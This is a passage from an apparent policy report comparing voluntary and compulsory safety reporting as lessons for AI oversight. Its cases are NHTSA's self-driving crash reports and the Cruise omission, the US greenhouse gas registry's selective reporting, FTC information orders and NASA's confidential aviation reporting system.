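It is unclear from the promises alone whether the developers were answering an informal request or a legal demand. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can send an information notice, which a company must answer. The maximum fine for ignoring one is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and knowingly making a false statement in reply is a criminal offence. An informal letter carries neither penalty, but companies know that a notice could follow, so answering the letter is weaker evidence of goodwill than answering a researcher's questionnaire.

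These powers concern personal data, so the regulator could use an information notice to ask whether a developer trained its model on people's private messages, but not to collect general statistics on AI incidents. If a developer promises to explain more clearly how it uses people's data, the public still doesn't learn how many people it previously misled.

### Confidentiality, lawsuits and free speech

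The FTC will publish far less about each company than eSafety did. American law bars it from publishing trade secrets, and it has promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. With some exceptions, it must also give a company ten days' notice before disclosing an answer the company marked as confidential. The FTC might therefore report that several companies ignored warnings from their staff, without naming the companies. Legislators could still use that finding, but it wouldn't help parents choose a chatbot.

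eSafety also held some information back. It withheld details that could affect public safety, and converted the number of AI models that each company used into percentages. Its report shows that complete secrecy isn't necessary to protect commercial information.

Companies can challenge compulsory orders in court, but American judges have generally let agencies demand a wide range of information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's power to order special reports, provided that the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. Even an unsuccessful challenge can cause long delays. In 1974 the FTC began ordering hundreds of large manufacturers to report separate financial figures for each line of business. Many sued, and a federal appeals court didn't uphold the orders until 1978.

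A court can also block an order because of the agency's motives. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company that had publicly criticised the government could make a similar argument, but it would need evidence of retaliation.

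The First Amendment limits what American governments can force companies to say. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services. They have been much less tolerant of rules that require statements involving a judgment about speech.

Two Californian cases from 2024 show that courts can block reporting requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so confidentiality doesn't necessarily make a reporting requirement lawful.

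A requirement to report how many minors use a chatbot, or how many complaints their parents have made, would probably be easier to defend in court than a requirement to explain how the chatbot's conversations might harm minors. The FTC's order covers both kinds of information, but it relies heavily on existing records and is part of a study rather than a permanent duty. A law requiring every chatbot company to publish similar answers each year would be more exposed to a free-speech challenge, especially if it required opinions as well as figures.

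## Self-driving cars in the United States, from voluntary to compulsory crash reports

The FTC required a single report from each chatbot company that received its order. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to keep reporting certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA had spent the previous four years inviting much of the same industry to share information voluntarily, so this case shows what one regulator got from voluntary and mandatory reporting.

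The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to pay attention the whole time.

### Four years of invitations

In September 2017 NHTSA invited companies working on automated driving systems to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 suggested topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and the conditions in which the vehicle was designed to drive. Companies chose the format and the level of detail, and NHTSA did not approve or grade the results. Waymo was the first to publish. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* complained that Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure", but gave the company credit for publishing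 anything.

In June 2020, NHTSA added a second programme, AV TEST, a public website with a map of where companies were testing automated vehicles. Companies could add the number of vehicles, their routes and the training of their safety drivers. Nine companies signed up at the start, and 26 were taking part by January 2021, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. NHTSA opens AV TEST autonomous vehicle tracking program to all stakeholders* (2021). Tesla, Baidu, Amazon and Pony.ai were among the companies that declined to provide data.

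| Date | Voluntary step | Companies that took it | Companies that could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Published a self-assessment | 16 | No count |
| 2020 | Published a self-assessment | 20 | At least 80 |
| October 2024 | Published a self-assessment | 27 | 59 |
| January 2021 | Joined AV TEST | 26 | At least 80 |
| June 2023 | Submitted anything to AV TEST | At most 19 | 108 |

The 2019 figure comes from NHTSA slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, gave the figures of 20 and 80 when NHTSA launched AV TEST in 2020. The last row comes from OOIDA (2023), a truck drivers' association, which compared AV TEST with the companies listed in the compulsory order. That comparison is a little unfair, because the order also covers carmakers that sell only Level 2 systems and have no automated vehicles to test.

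Participation in the self-assessments seems to have risen from 25% to 46% between 2020 and 2024, but more than half of the rise came from a drop in the number of eligible companies. If there had still been 80 eligible companies, the 27 that published would have been 34% of them.

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, staff arrived at the figure of 59 by merging the list of published self-assessments with California's list of permit holders and the list of companies that had filed crash reports under the 2021 order. They then removed companies no longer operating in the United States. The permit and crash-report lists exist only because the law requires companies to get a permit or report a crash. With the voluntary list alone, NHTSA would not have known how many companies had not published a self-assessment.

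NHTSA knew of no company that had fully updated its self-assessment, although two had added an appendix. By August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, plus nine whose links no longer worked. The 26 still included Apple, which had given up on building a car two years earlier, but Tesla was on neither list.

Even if every company had participated, NHTSA would have learned little about safety, because it didn't ask in its guidance for the number of crashes or the miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, wanted companies to say where they would publish these figures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA replied that both changes would go beyond its 2017 policy, which it wasn't revising.

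NHTSA gave OOIDA a similar answer about AV TEST, writing in its *Supporting Statement* for the programme that making reports compulsory or adding safety data was "outside of the scope of the project". The agency also acknowledged that a company could register a test and never report when it ended. AV TEST could help residents find out who was testing on their streets, but not whether the cars were crashing.

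### What the order requires

NHTSA based the order on a law that lets it require "any person" to file reports or answer questions. The order is a compulsory request because it names each company it binds, but it works like a standing reporting duty. NHTSA itself has to add new companies to the list. It named 106 in May 2026.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the crash was serious enough and the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. The table shows the order's rules.

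| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
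| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that fails to report fully, truthfully and on time faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

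The order's reporting threshold is far lower than those in the AI laws. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, the company must report it to a federal database, while California law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face hack. But NHTSA does not require companies to report near-misses, because it thinks reporting them would be too burdensome.

### How the rules have changed

The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. It also required monthly reports of every other crash involving an automated driving system, however slight the damage. An amendment in August 2021 changed only how companies submit their reports. Another took effect in May 2023. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), it included some changes the industry had wanted, such as a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes.

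In December 2024, Reuters reported that President Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the order, a change that Tesla would have welcomed. The new administration kept the order but weakened it. The 2025 amendment abolished the one-day deadline and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nobody went to hospital, no airbag went off and no vulnerable road user was struck. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but said that the new version did little about underreporting.

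The $1,000 threshold exempts only crashes in which someone else hit the automated vehicle and caused minor damage, so it removes fewer crashes than it might seem to. NHTSA says it designed the exemption mainly to filter out crashes in which the vehicle was standing still. This is sensible for finding defects, although a robotaxi that keeps stopping abruptly in traffic may make such collisions more likely.

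Another change, which got less attention but matters more for selection bias, ended the requirement that companies with automated driving systems file a report every month even if they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from its files whether a company that reported nothing had no crashes or forgot to report them. Under the old rule, a company that hid a crash also had to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

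### What NHTSA has received

NHTSA published its first summary in June 2022, covering about ten months.

| System | Crashes | Companies with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | 130 | Waymo 62, Transdev 34, Cruise 23 |
| Level 2 system | 392 | Tesla 273, Honda 90, Subaru 10 |

The number of reports is now much larger. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA expected about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems from 67 companies, and 3,704 on Level 2 systems from 43 companies. Most of the increase is probably because more of these vehicles are on the road.

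In December 2024 NHTSA told Reuters that it had received data on more than 2,700 crashes, and that the data had influenced ten investigations into six companies and nine recalls by four companies. That October, it had opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to mean much statistically, but they were enough to suggest a specific defect. Neither voluntary programme asked for information that could have prompted such an investigation.

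### Why the counts mislead

Tesla accounted for 70% of the Level 2 crashes in the first summary, but this doesn't show that its system was more dangerous than Honda's. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others may hear about it only if the owner complains. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on.

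If Tesla had learned of 90% of its Level 2 crashes, its 273 reports would imply about 303 crashes. Honda would have had about as many if it had learned of only 30% of its own. Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages, so detection bias could explain the ranking.

Tesla also misses some crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla receives data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to police. Tesla may also receive no data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash damages its antenna. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported some crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

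Robotaxi crashes are less likely to go undetected, because the company owns the vehicles and they carry many sensors and cameras. But the crash counts still can't be turned into crash rates, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Without mileage, Waymo's 62 crashes can't be compared with Cruise's 23. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation.

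California requires companies that test automated vehicles there to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when a human driver has to take over or the system switches itself off. In the year to November 2021, Waymo reported 292 disengagements in 2.3 million miles, or about one every 8,000 miles. Cruise reported 21 in 876,000 miles, or about one every 42,000.

Cruise looked five times as good as Waymo by this measure two years before it lost its permits over a crash. The companies drove on different roads, and each had some discretion over which takeovers to count as disengagements. VentureBeat notes that critics have long said the rules allow companies to withhold some failures. A disengagement can also be a sign of caution, since a safety driver who takes over early may prevent a crash. Ranking companies by disengagements therefore rewards those that tell their drivers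 to wait before taking over.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three answers as confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The narrative matters most to outsiders, because without it they often can't tell whether the robotaxi hit the other car or was hit by it. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives for its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while the public could read Waymo's. NHTSA still sees the full text, so redaction limits outside scrutiny more than NHTSA's own.

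Some companies have also misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and a single crash can appear in the files more than once. Crash numbers from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable because the reporting thresholds changed.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes the mileage that NHTSA doesn't collect. In December 2023 its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, reported on 7.1 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 85%.

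The researchers took the crashes from Waymo's compulsory reports, so an outsider can check that part of the calculation. A rate of 0.41 crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles is about three crashes. The reports alone don't show whether three crashes is a good record, because that depends on the mileage and the crash rate of human drivers. The mileage comes from Waymo, and the human rate depends on estimates of how many minor injuries drivers never report to the police.

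If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reported, its rate would be about 0.85 crashes per million miles, still 70% below the human estimate. Chance also matters because there were only three crashes. At the reported mileage, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.23, well below the human estimate of 2.78. The finding that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes is therefore fairly robust, but the exact figure of 85% is not.

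This is better evidence than a purely voluntary safety claim. Waymo chose to publish the study, and might not have if the results had been bad. But it couldn't easily leave an embarrassing crash out of the count, because NHTSA already had a report of it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

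Over the following days, Cruise sent NHTSA written reports on the crash that left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it at a meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

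Cruise insisted that it had shown regulators the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that staff had tried to play it in several meetings but had trouble with their internet connection. They didn't mention the dragging aloud because they meant for the video to show it. This may explain what happened in the meetings, but it can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of a written report.

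NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay a further $500,000. California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxis, imposed a $112,500 penalty. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

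Cruise had reported the crash promptly, so a regulator that only checked whether reports arrived would have found nothing wrong. The omission was discovered because the car had recorded the dragging and two regulators had talked to each other. The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its fleet size and miles driven, which the order doesn't require of anyone else.

### The industry's objections

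NHTSA asked for comments in March 2026, when it applied to renew the order's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Most of the fourteen comments supported keeping the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, objected to continuing it in its current form.

Its main complaint was about the burden of reporting. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, divided between an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, and that the whole industry spends 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours per company. The agency estimates that writing one voluntary self-assessment takes 600 hours, which is more than the average company spends on three years of crash reports.

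The Alliance replied that companies must also examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under an older reporting rule, carmakers received about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims a year between 2018 and 2022. Spending 15 minutes checking each one would add 4,500 hours, or 23%, to NHTSA's estimate. The order's definition of notice is broader than the older rule's, so the true figure could be higher. NHTSA said its estimates were averages and didn't change them. The Alliance is probably right that the agency has underestimated the work, but even double NHTSA's estimate would be modest for an industry of this size.

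The Alliance also wanted to end Level 2 reporting, because about half of new vehicles now offer these systems and NHTSA has other sources, such as complaints from owners. NHTSA answered that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. Another proposal was to count a crash only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, as in a European rule, instead of the 30 seconds before it. This would exclude a crash that happened ten seconds after a confused driver took back control. NHTSA kept the longer period because handing over control takes time and drivers can be unsure whether they or the system is driving.

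NHTSA has been firmer on confidentiality than most of the regulators in the AI cases. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields, but it promised no secrecy for the rest of what the order requires because, it said, police forces and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public. Other commenters wanted someone independent to verify the reports, but NHTSA said this would delay them and that it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints.

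The Alliance is right that the data can't support fair comparisons, as NHTSA acknowledges. A requirement to report mileage would fix much of the problem. The Alliance didn't ask for one, though it said it would support a national database if states could no longer impose their own reporting rules.

NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in January 2025. It would have offered possible exemptions from vehicle standards to companies that accepted extra reporting and public disclosure. The Alliance warned that the burdens would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026 after concluding that participation would be "minimal", according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

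The compulsory order remains in place, but the 2025 version expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reported in July that the planned regulation was still on the government's agenda.

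## The US voluntary greenhouse gas registry

From 1994, American electric utilities could voluntarily report their greenhouse gas reductions to one federal agency, and were required by law to report the fuel they burned to another. Because the fuel records covered both utilities that volunteered and utilities that didn't, researchers could compare the two groups' actual records, which NHTSA's voluntary programmes never allowed.

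### What companies could report

Section 1605 of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 ordered a national inventory of emissions and, in part (b), a voluntary registry. Congress didn't want the inventory to become a new burden on business. The statutory text in the Energy Information Administration's *National Inventory and Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases (Section 1605)* requires officials to use available data and gives them no new power to collect data.

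The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, opened the registry in 1994. Companies, public bodies, non-profits and households could file annual reports, according to the EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program*. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) counted 417 participants up to the 2004 reporting year and described the original rules as "intentionally flexible".

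| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Scope | The whole company or individual projects, with the company drawing the boundary |
| Baseline | A year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been |
| Measure | Total emissions or emissions per unit of output |
| Kind of reduction | The company's own emissions, other people's emissions that it influenced, or carbon stored in trees and plants |

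Suppose a utility emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It builds a wind farm that cuts emissions by 0.2 million tonnes and a coal plant that adds 1 million. Its emissions rise to 10.8 million tonnes, but under the registry's rules it can report only the wind farm and claim a reduction of 0.2 million tonnes.

In one year in the late 1990s, the registry had 105 participants from the power industry, including nearly all of the largest generating utilities, according to ES Magazine's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise*. Participants from all sectors claimed reductions of 212 million tonnes that year, about 3.2% of American emissions. NRDC, an environmental group, told the Senate that the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 25% between 1990 and 2000.

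### Why a utility would join

*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) describes several motives for reporting to the registry. The Department of Energy promoted it as a source of good publicity and better relations with regulators. Consultants advised companies that voluntary cuts might delay regulation. If regulation came anyway, companies might be able to claim credit for reductions they had already reported.

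That credit could have come at competitors' expense. CEI, a free-market think tank that opposed the idea, gives an example in which four utilities share 80 emission allowances, so each would normally get 20. If utilities A and B earn 10 credits each for early reductions, the government subtracts those 20 credits from the total and divides the remaining 60 allowances equally, 15 to each utility. A and B end up with 25 each, while C and D have 15 each and must cut their emissions further or buy allowances, probably from A and B.

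Congress never passed a national cap on greenhouse gases, so companies never received this reward. But a utility in the 1990s couldn't have known that, and filing a report on a wind farm was an easy way to prepare for a cap.

### Comparing the reports with fuel use

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, modeled a firm that weighs economic and political incentives as it decides, at the same time, how much to cut its emissions and what to disclose. They then compared electric utilities' reported reductions with the actual changes in their emissions, using data from 1996 to 2003 and a 1995 baseline.

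The actual emissions came from Form 1, an annual report that utilities must file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer and an independent accountant must both certify the form, and the officer can face significant penalties if it is wrong. The registry had none of these safeguards.

Kim and Lyon's 2014 paper calculates a utility's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burned, which is simple because power plants had no practical way of capturing carbon at the time. Each quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) of heat from coal contains 25.97 million tonnes of carbon, and the same heat from natural gas contains 14.47 million. Multiplying by 3.7 converts carbon to carbon dioxide. A utility that burned 10 trillion Btu of coal therefore emitted about 0.96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.54 million if it had burned gas.

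Some smokestacks also had monitors, but these could overstate emissions by 10% to 30% because of turbulence in the stack. Where fuel data were missing, the researchers used the monitor readings and scaled them down by about a quarter.

Kim and Lyon found that the participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that emissions at the non-participants fell. In an early version of the study, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), actual emissions had increased in 323 of 550 reports (59%).

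The published study also found that participation had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity (emissions per unit of electricity) changed over time. Joining doesn't seem to have made utilities cleaner or dirtier.

### Who joined and what they counted

The utilities that joined tended to be large and under strong pressure from regulators. The early version also described them as facing growing demand, which probably explains much of the rise in their emissions.

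The evidence on environmental groups is less settled. In the 2007 version, utilities were more likely to join in states where these groups had many members. The 2011 article reports that they were less likely to join, and suggests that the groups saw the registry as greenwash, a way for companies to look greener than they were. The later result should carry more weight, but the finding reversed between drafts, so it may be sensitive to the method.

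Selection therefore made the industry look worse, because the firms that volunteered had a worse emissions trend than those that didn't. Disclosure theory predicts that firms with good news come forward, which would reverse the sign of the bias in the earlier formula. The registry was flattering because participants reported selectively. An invented example separates the error caused by who volunteered from the error caused by what they reported.

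Suppose six of ten equally large utilities join. Their emissions rise by an average of 5%, but they report a fall of 3%. Emissions at the other four fall by 2%. The true change for the industry is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.2%.

If the joiners had reported their full emissions, a government relying on them would have estimated a rise of 5%, which is 2.8 percentage points too high. Their choice of what to count lowers the figure by 8 points, to −3%, so the final estimate is 5.2 points too low. If the other four utilities also joined and understated their figures by the same 8 points, the estimate would be even less accurate, at −5.8%.

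Real utilities were less uniform. The 2014 paper looked more closely at 54 participants, using 396 annual observations from 1995 to 2003. It measured the gap between a utility's reported reduction (R) and its actual reduction (A) as (R − A) / R. The utility with the wind farm and the coal plant would have R = 0.2 and A = −0.8, for a score of 5. An accurate company-wide figure would score 0.

Many utilities exaggerated their emission cuts, but many others reported less than they had achieved, which Kim and Lyon call brownwash. They argue that growing utilities exaggerate because they need permits and goodwill from regulators. Utilities in deregulated markets, especially unprofitable ones, may hide green spending from shareholders. One study they cite found that share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emission cuts.

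The way the score is calculated may explain some of this pattern. If a utility's output grows, its total emissions rise and its score goes up even if it reports the same projects as before. If demand falls, its emissions fall without any project to report. Even so, the mixture of errors means a government can't correct the total by subtracting a standard allowance for exaggeration.

The utilities rejected the accusation of greenwash. In a Forbes article copied in Patagonia Under Siege's *Utilities Reject 'Greenwash' Claims* (2007), a FirstEnergy spokesperson said nobody had asked companies to subtract increases from burning more coal. American Electric Power called the registry a way of sharing ideas and said it had been open about its rising emissions. This reasonably defends the companies, which Thomas Lyon agreed weren't lying, but it does little to defend the registry as a source of statistics.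 An official at Entergy, another participating utility, said the case showed where voluntary systems fail and that the company wanted stronger rules.

President George W. Bush ordered improvements to the registry in 2002, and the Department of Energy issued guidelines in 2006 that emphasised emissions from whole companies. It planned to start collecting reports under them in 2009, but suspended the programme in 2011 because of budget cuts. Company-wide reporting would have prevented much of the selective reporting by participants, but companies could still have chosen not to participate.

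### The compulsory register

By then the Environmental Protection Agency had its own Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Since 2010 it has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and it publishes the results. Companies certify their own figures. The agency runs automated checks and follows up on reports that look wrong, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

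About 8,000 sites, including most of the power industry's large plants, reported some 2.6 billion tonnes of emissions for 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Trump EPA to Stop Tracking Emissions From Biggest Polluters* (2025). In 2022, 1,332 power plants reported combined emissions of 1.585 billion tonnes to EPA. The sector's emissions had fallen by 25% since 2013 as gas and renewables replaced coal. A company couldn't produce such a fall by reporting its wind farms and leaving out its coal plants.

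The data also feed the national emissions inventory (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). EDGI, an outside group that monitors environmental data, uses the data in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) to work out who is responsible for emissions.

In September 2025 the agency proposed ending the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitters, which it said would save up to $2.4 billion. Spread over 8,000 sites, that is about $300,000 each over the whole period of the estimate, much more than a few hours of paperwork would cost. The agency argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't require it to collect most of this information and that the programme isn't directly related to a potential regulation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*. Oil and gas is the exception,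 because Congress passed a charge on methane emissions that depends on reported data. Congress has since postponed the charge, which will begin with 2034 emissions, according to EPA (2026).

The programme was still in force in mid-2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to 30 October, by which time the agency expected to have finished the repeal. It doesn't appear to have finished by early December. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reports that some states are expanding their own rules in the meantime.

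The oil and gas industry has tried to weaken methane reporting while preserving the mandatory federal reporting system, which it relies on, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026).

### Whether compulsory reporting changed emissions

A duty to report might improve the figures without changing what companies do. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) tested this by comparing power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the register began.

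Suppose both groups start with an emission rate of 1 tonne per unit of electricity, and the rate falls to 0.85 at the plants that must report and to 0.92 at the others. The method treats the second group's fall of 0.08 as the change that would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of mandatory reporting is a reduction of 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 tonnes per unit, or 7% of the starting rate.

The estimate was a 7% reduction in emission rates, rising to 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies. The comparison also requires data on emissions from before the register existed and from plants outside it, so the whole effect is unlikely to have come from companies changing how they filled in the form.

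Yang and colleagues also found signs that companies with plants in both groups had shifted emissions to the plants that didn't have to report. Some of the 7% may therefore be emissions that moved to those plants. Shifting also raises emissions at the comparison plants, which exaggerates the estimated benefit. The plants that had to report were larger, so they may have responded differently to other changes, such as cheap natural gas.

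Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than exists for the voluntary registry, where participation made no significant difference to carbon intensity. Compulsion alone may not explain the contrast, because the two studies cover different years and the compulsory register also published comparable figures for individual plants.

### Applying this to AI developers

The registry's problem with baselines could easily recur in AI. A developer might report that a new safeguard had cut the rate of harmful answers by 30%. If use of the product doubled over the same period, the number of harmful answers would still rise by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). To assess total harm, a government would need the number of harmful answers as well as the change in the rate.

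Volunteers also aren't necessarily the best performers. The AI companies that answered questionnaires generally scored better on safety than those that didn't, but the utilities that joined the registry had worse emission trends than those that stayed out. A company may join a voluntary scheme because of its size or political pressure, whatever its record.

The check that exposed the registry is much harder to apply to AI. Burning a tonne of a given coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and a utility has to buy the coal whether or not it cares about the climate. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, and a cloud company's bills could help to check a developer's claims about how much people use its model. But the number of incidents can't be calculated from the amount of use, because the same number of words from a chatbot can help with homework or with a fraud.

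Outsiders notice some AI incidents, as Hugging Face did, and can show that a company left one out of its report. But they can't give a reliable total, because they miss harms that nobody recognised or traced to an AI system.

Access is another obstacle. Kim and Lyon, as academics, could do their study because they could get the fuel data that utilities had to report. California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws. Even if those reports became detailed enough to check companies' voluntary claims, only officials could use them to do so unless the states gave researchers access.

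## Confidential safety reporting in aviation

Voluntary reporting has worked much better in American aviation than it did for self-driving cars or greenhouse gases. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, many from people describing their own mistakes.

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing detailed warnings to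 other airlines.

### How a report travels

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to run a reporting scheme itself in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, but pilots and others in the industry were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, to take over. Reynard, a former director of the system, calls NASA an "honest broker" in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA still helps fund the system and grants immunity to people who report.

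Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, other civilian pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
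2. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the details.
3. NASA removes the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, and returns it with a date stamp. It keeps no copy of the strip.
4. Analysts delete other identifying details, combine reports of the same event and add selected cases to a public database.
5. NASA destroys the original report.

The analysts are current or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. They can't have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

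Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish them. Second, filing a report can spare them a penalty even when the FAA learns of a violation some other way. For example, when a controller notices that a pilot has accidentally descended below the assigned altitude, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot produces the stamped strip to prove that a report went to NASA within ten days.

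The waiver of penalties doesn't cover deliberate violations, conduct that shows a lack of competence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes fall outside both protections, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Even an honest mistake may not qualify. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which a judge found a pilot's conduct neither deliberate nor "inadvertent", so the waiver did not apply.

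The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should escape penalties at all. Reynard believes keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thinks a reporting system could succeed without waiving penalties, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement.

### What the reports have uncovered

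NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, a report led the FAA to discover that two charts, one of them for controllers, showed different directions for the same holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while waiting). After another report, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of a taxiway.

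Reports can also influence industry-wide rules. NASA says such reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight.

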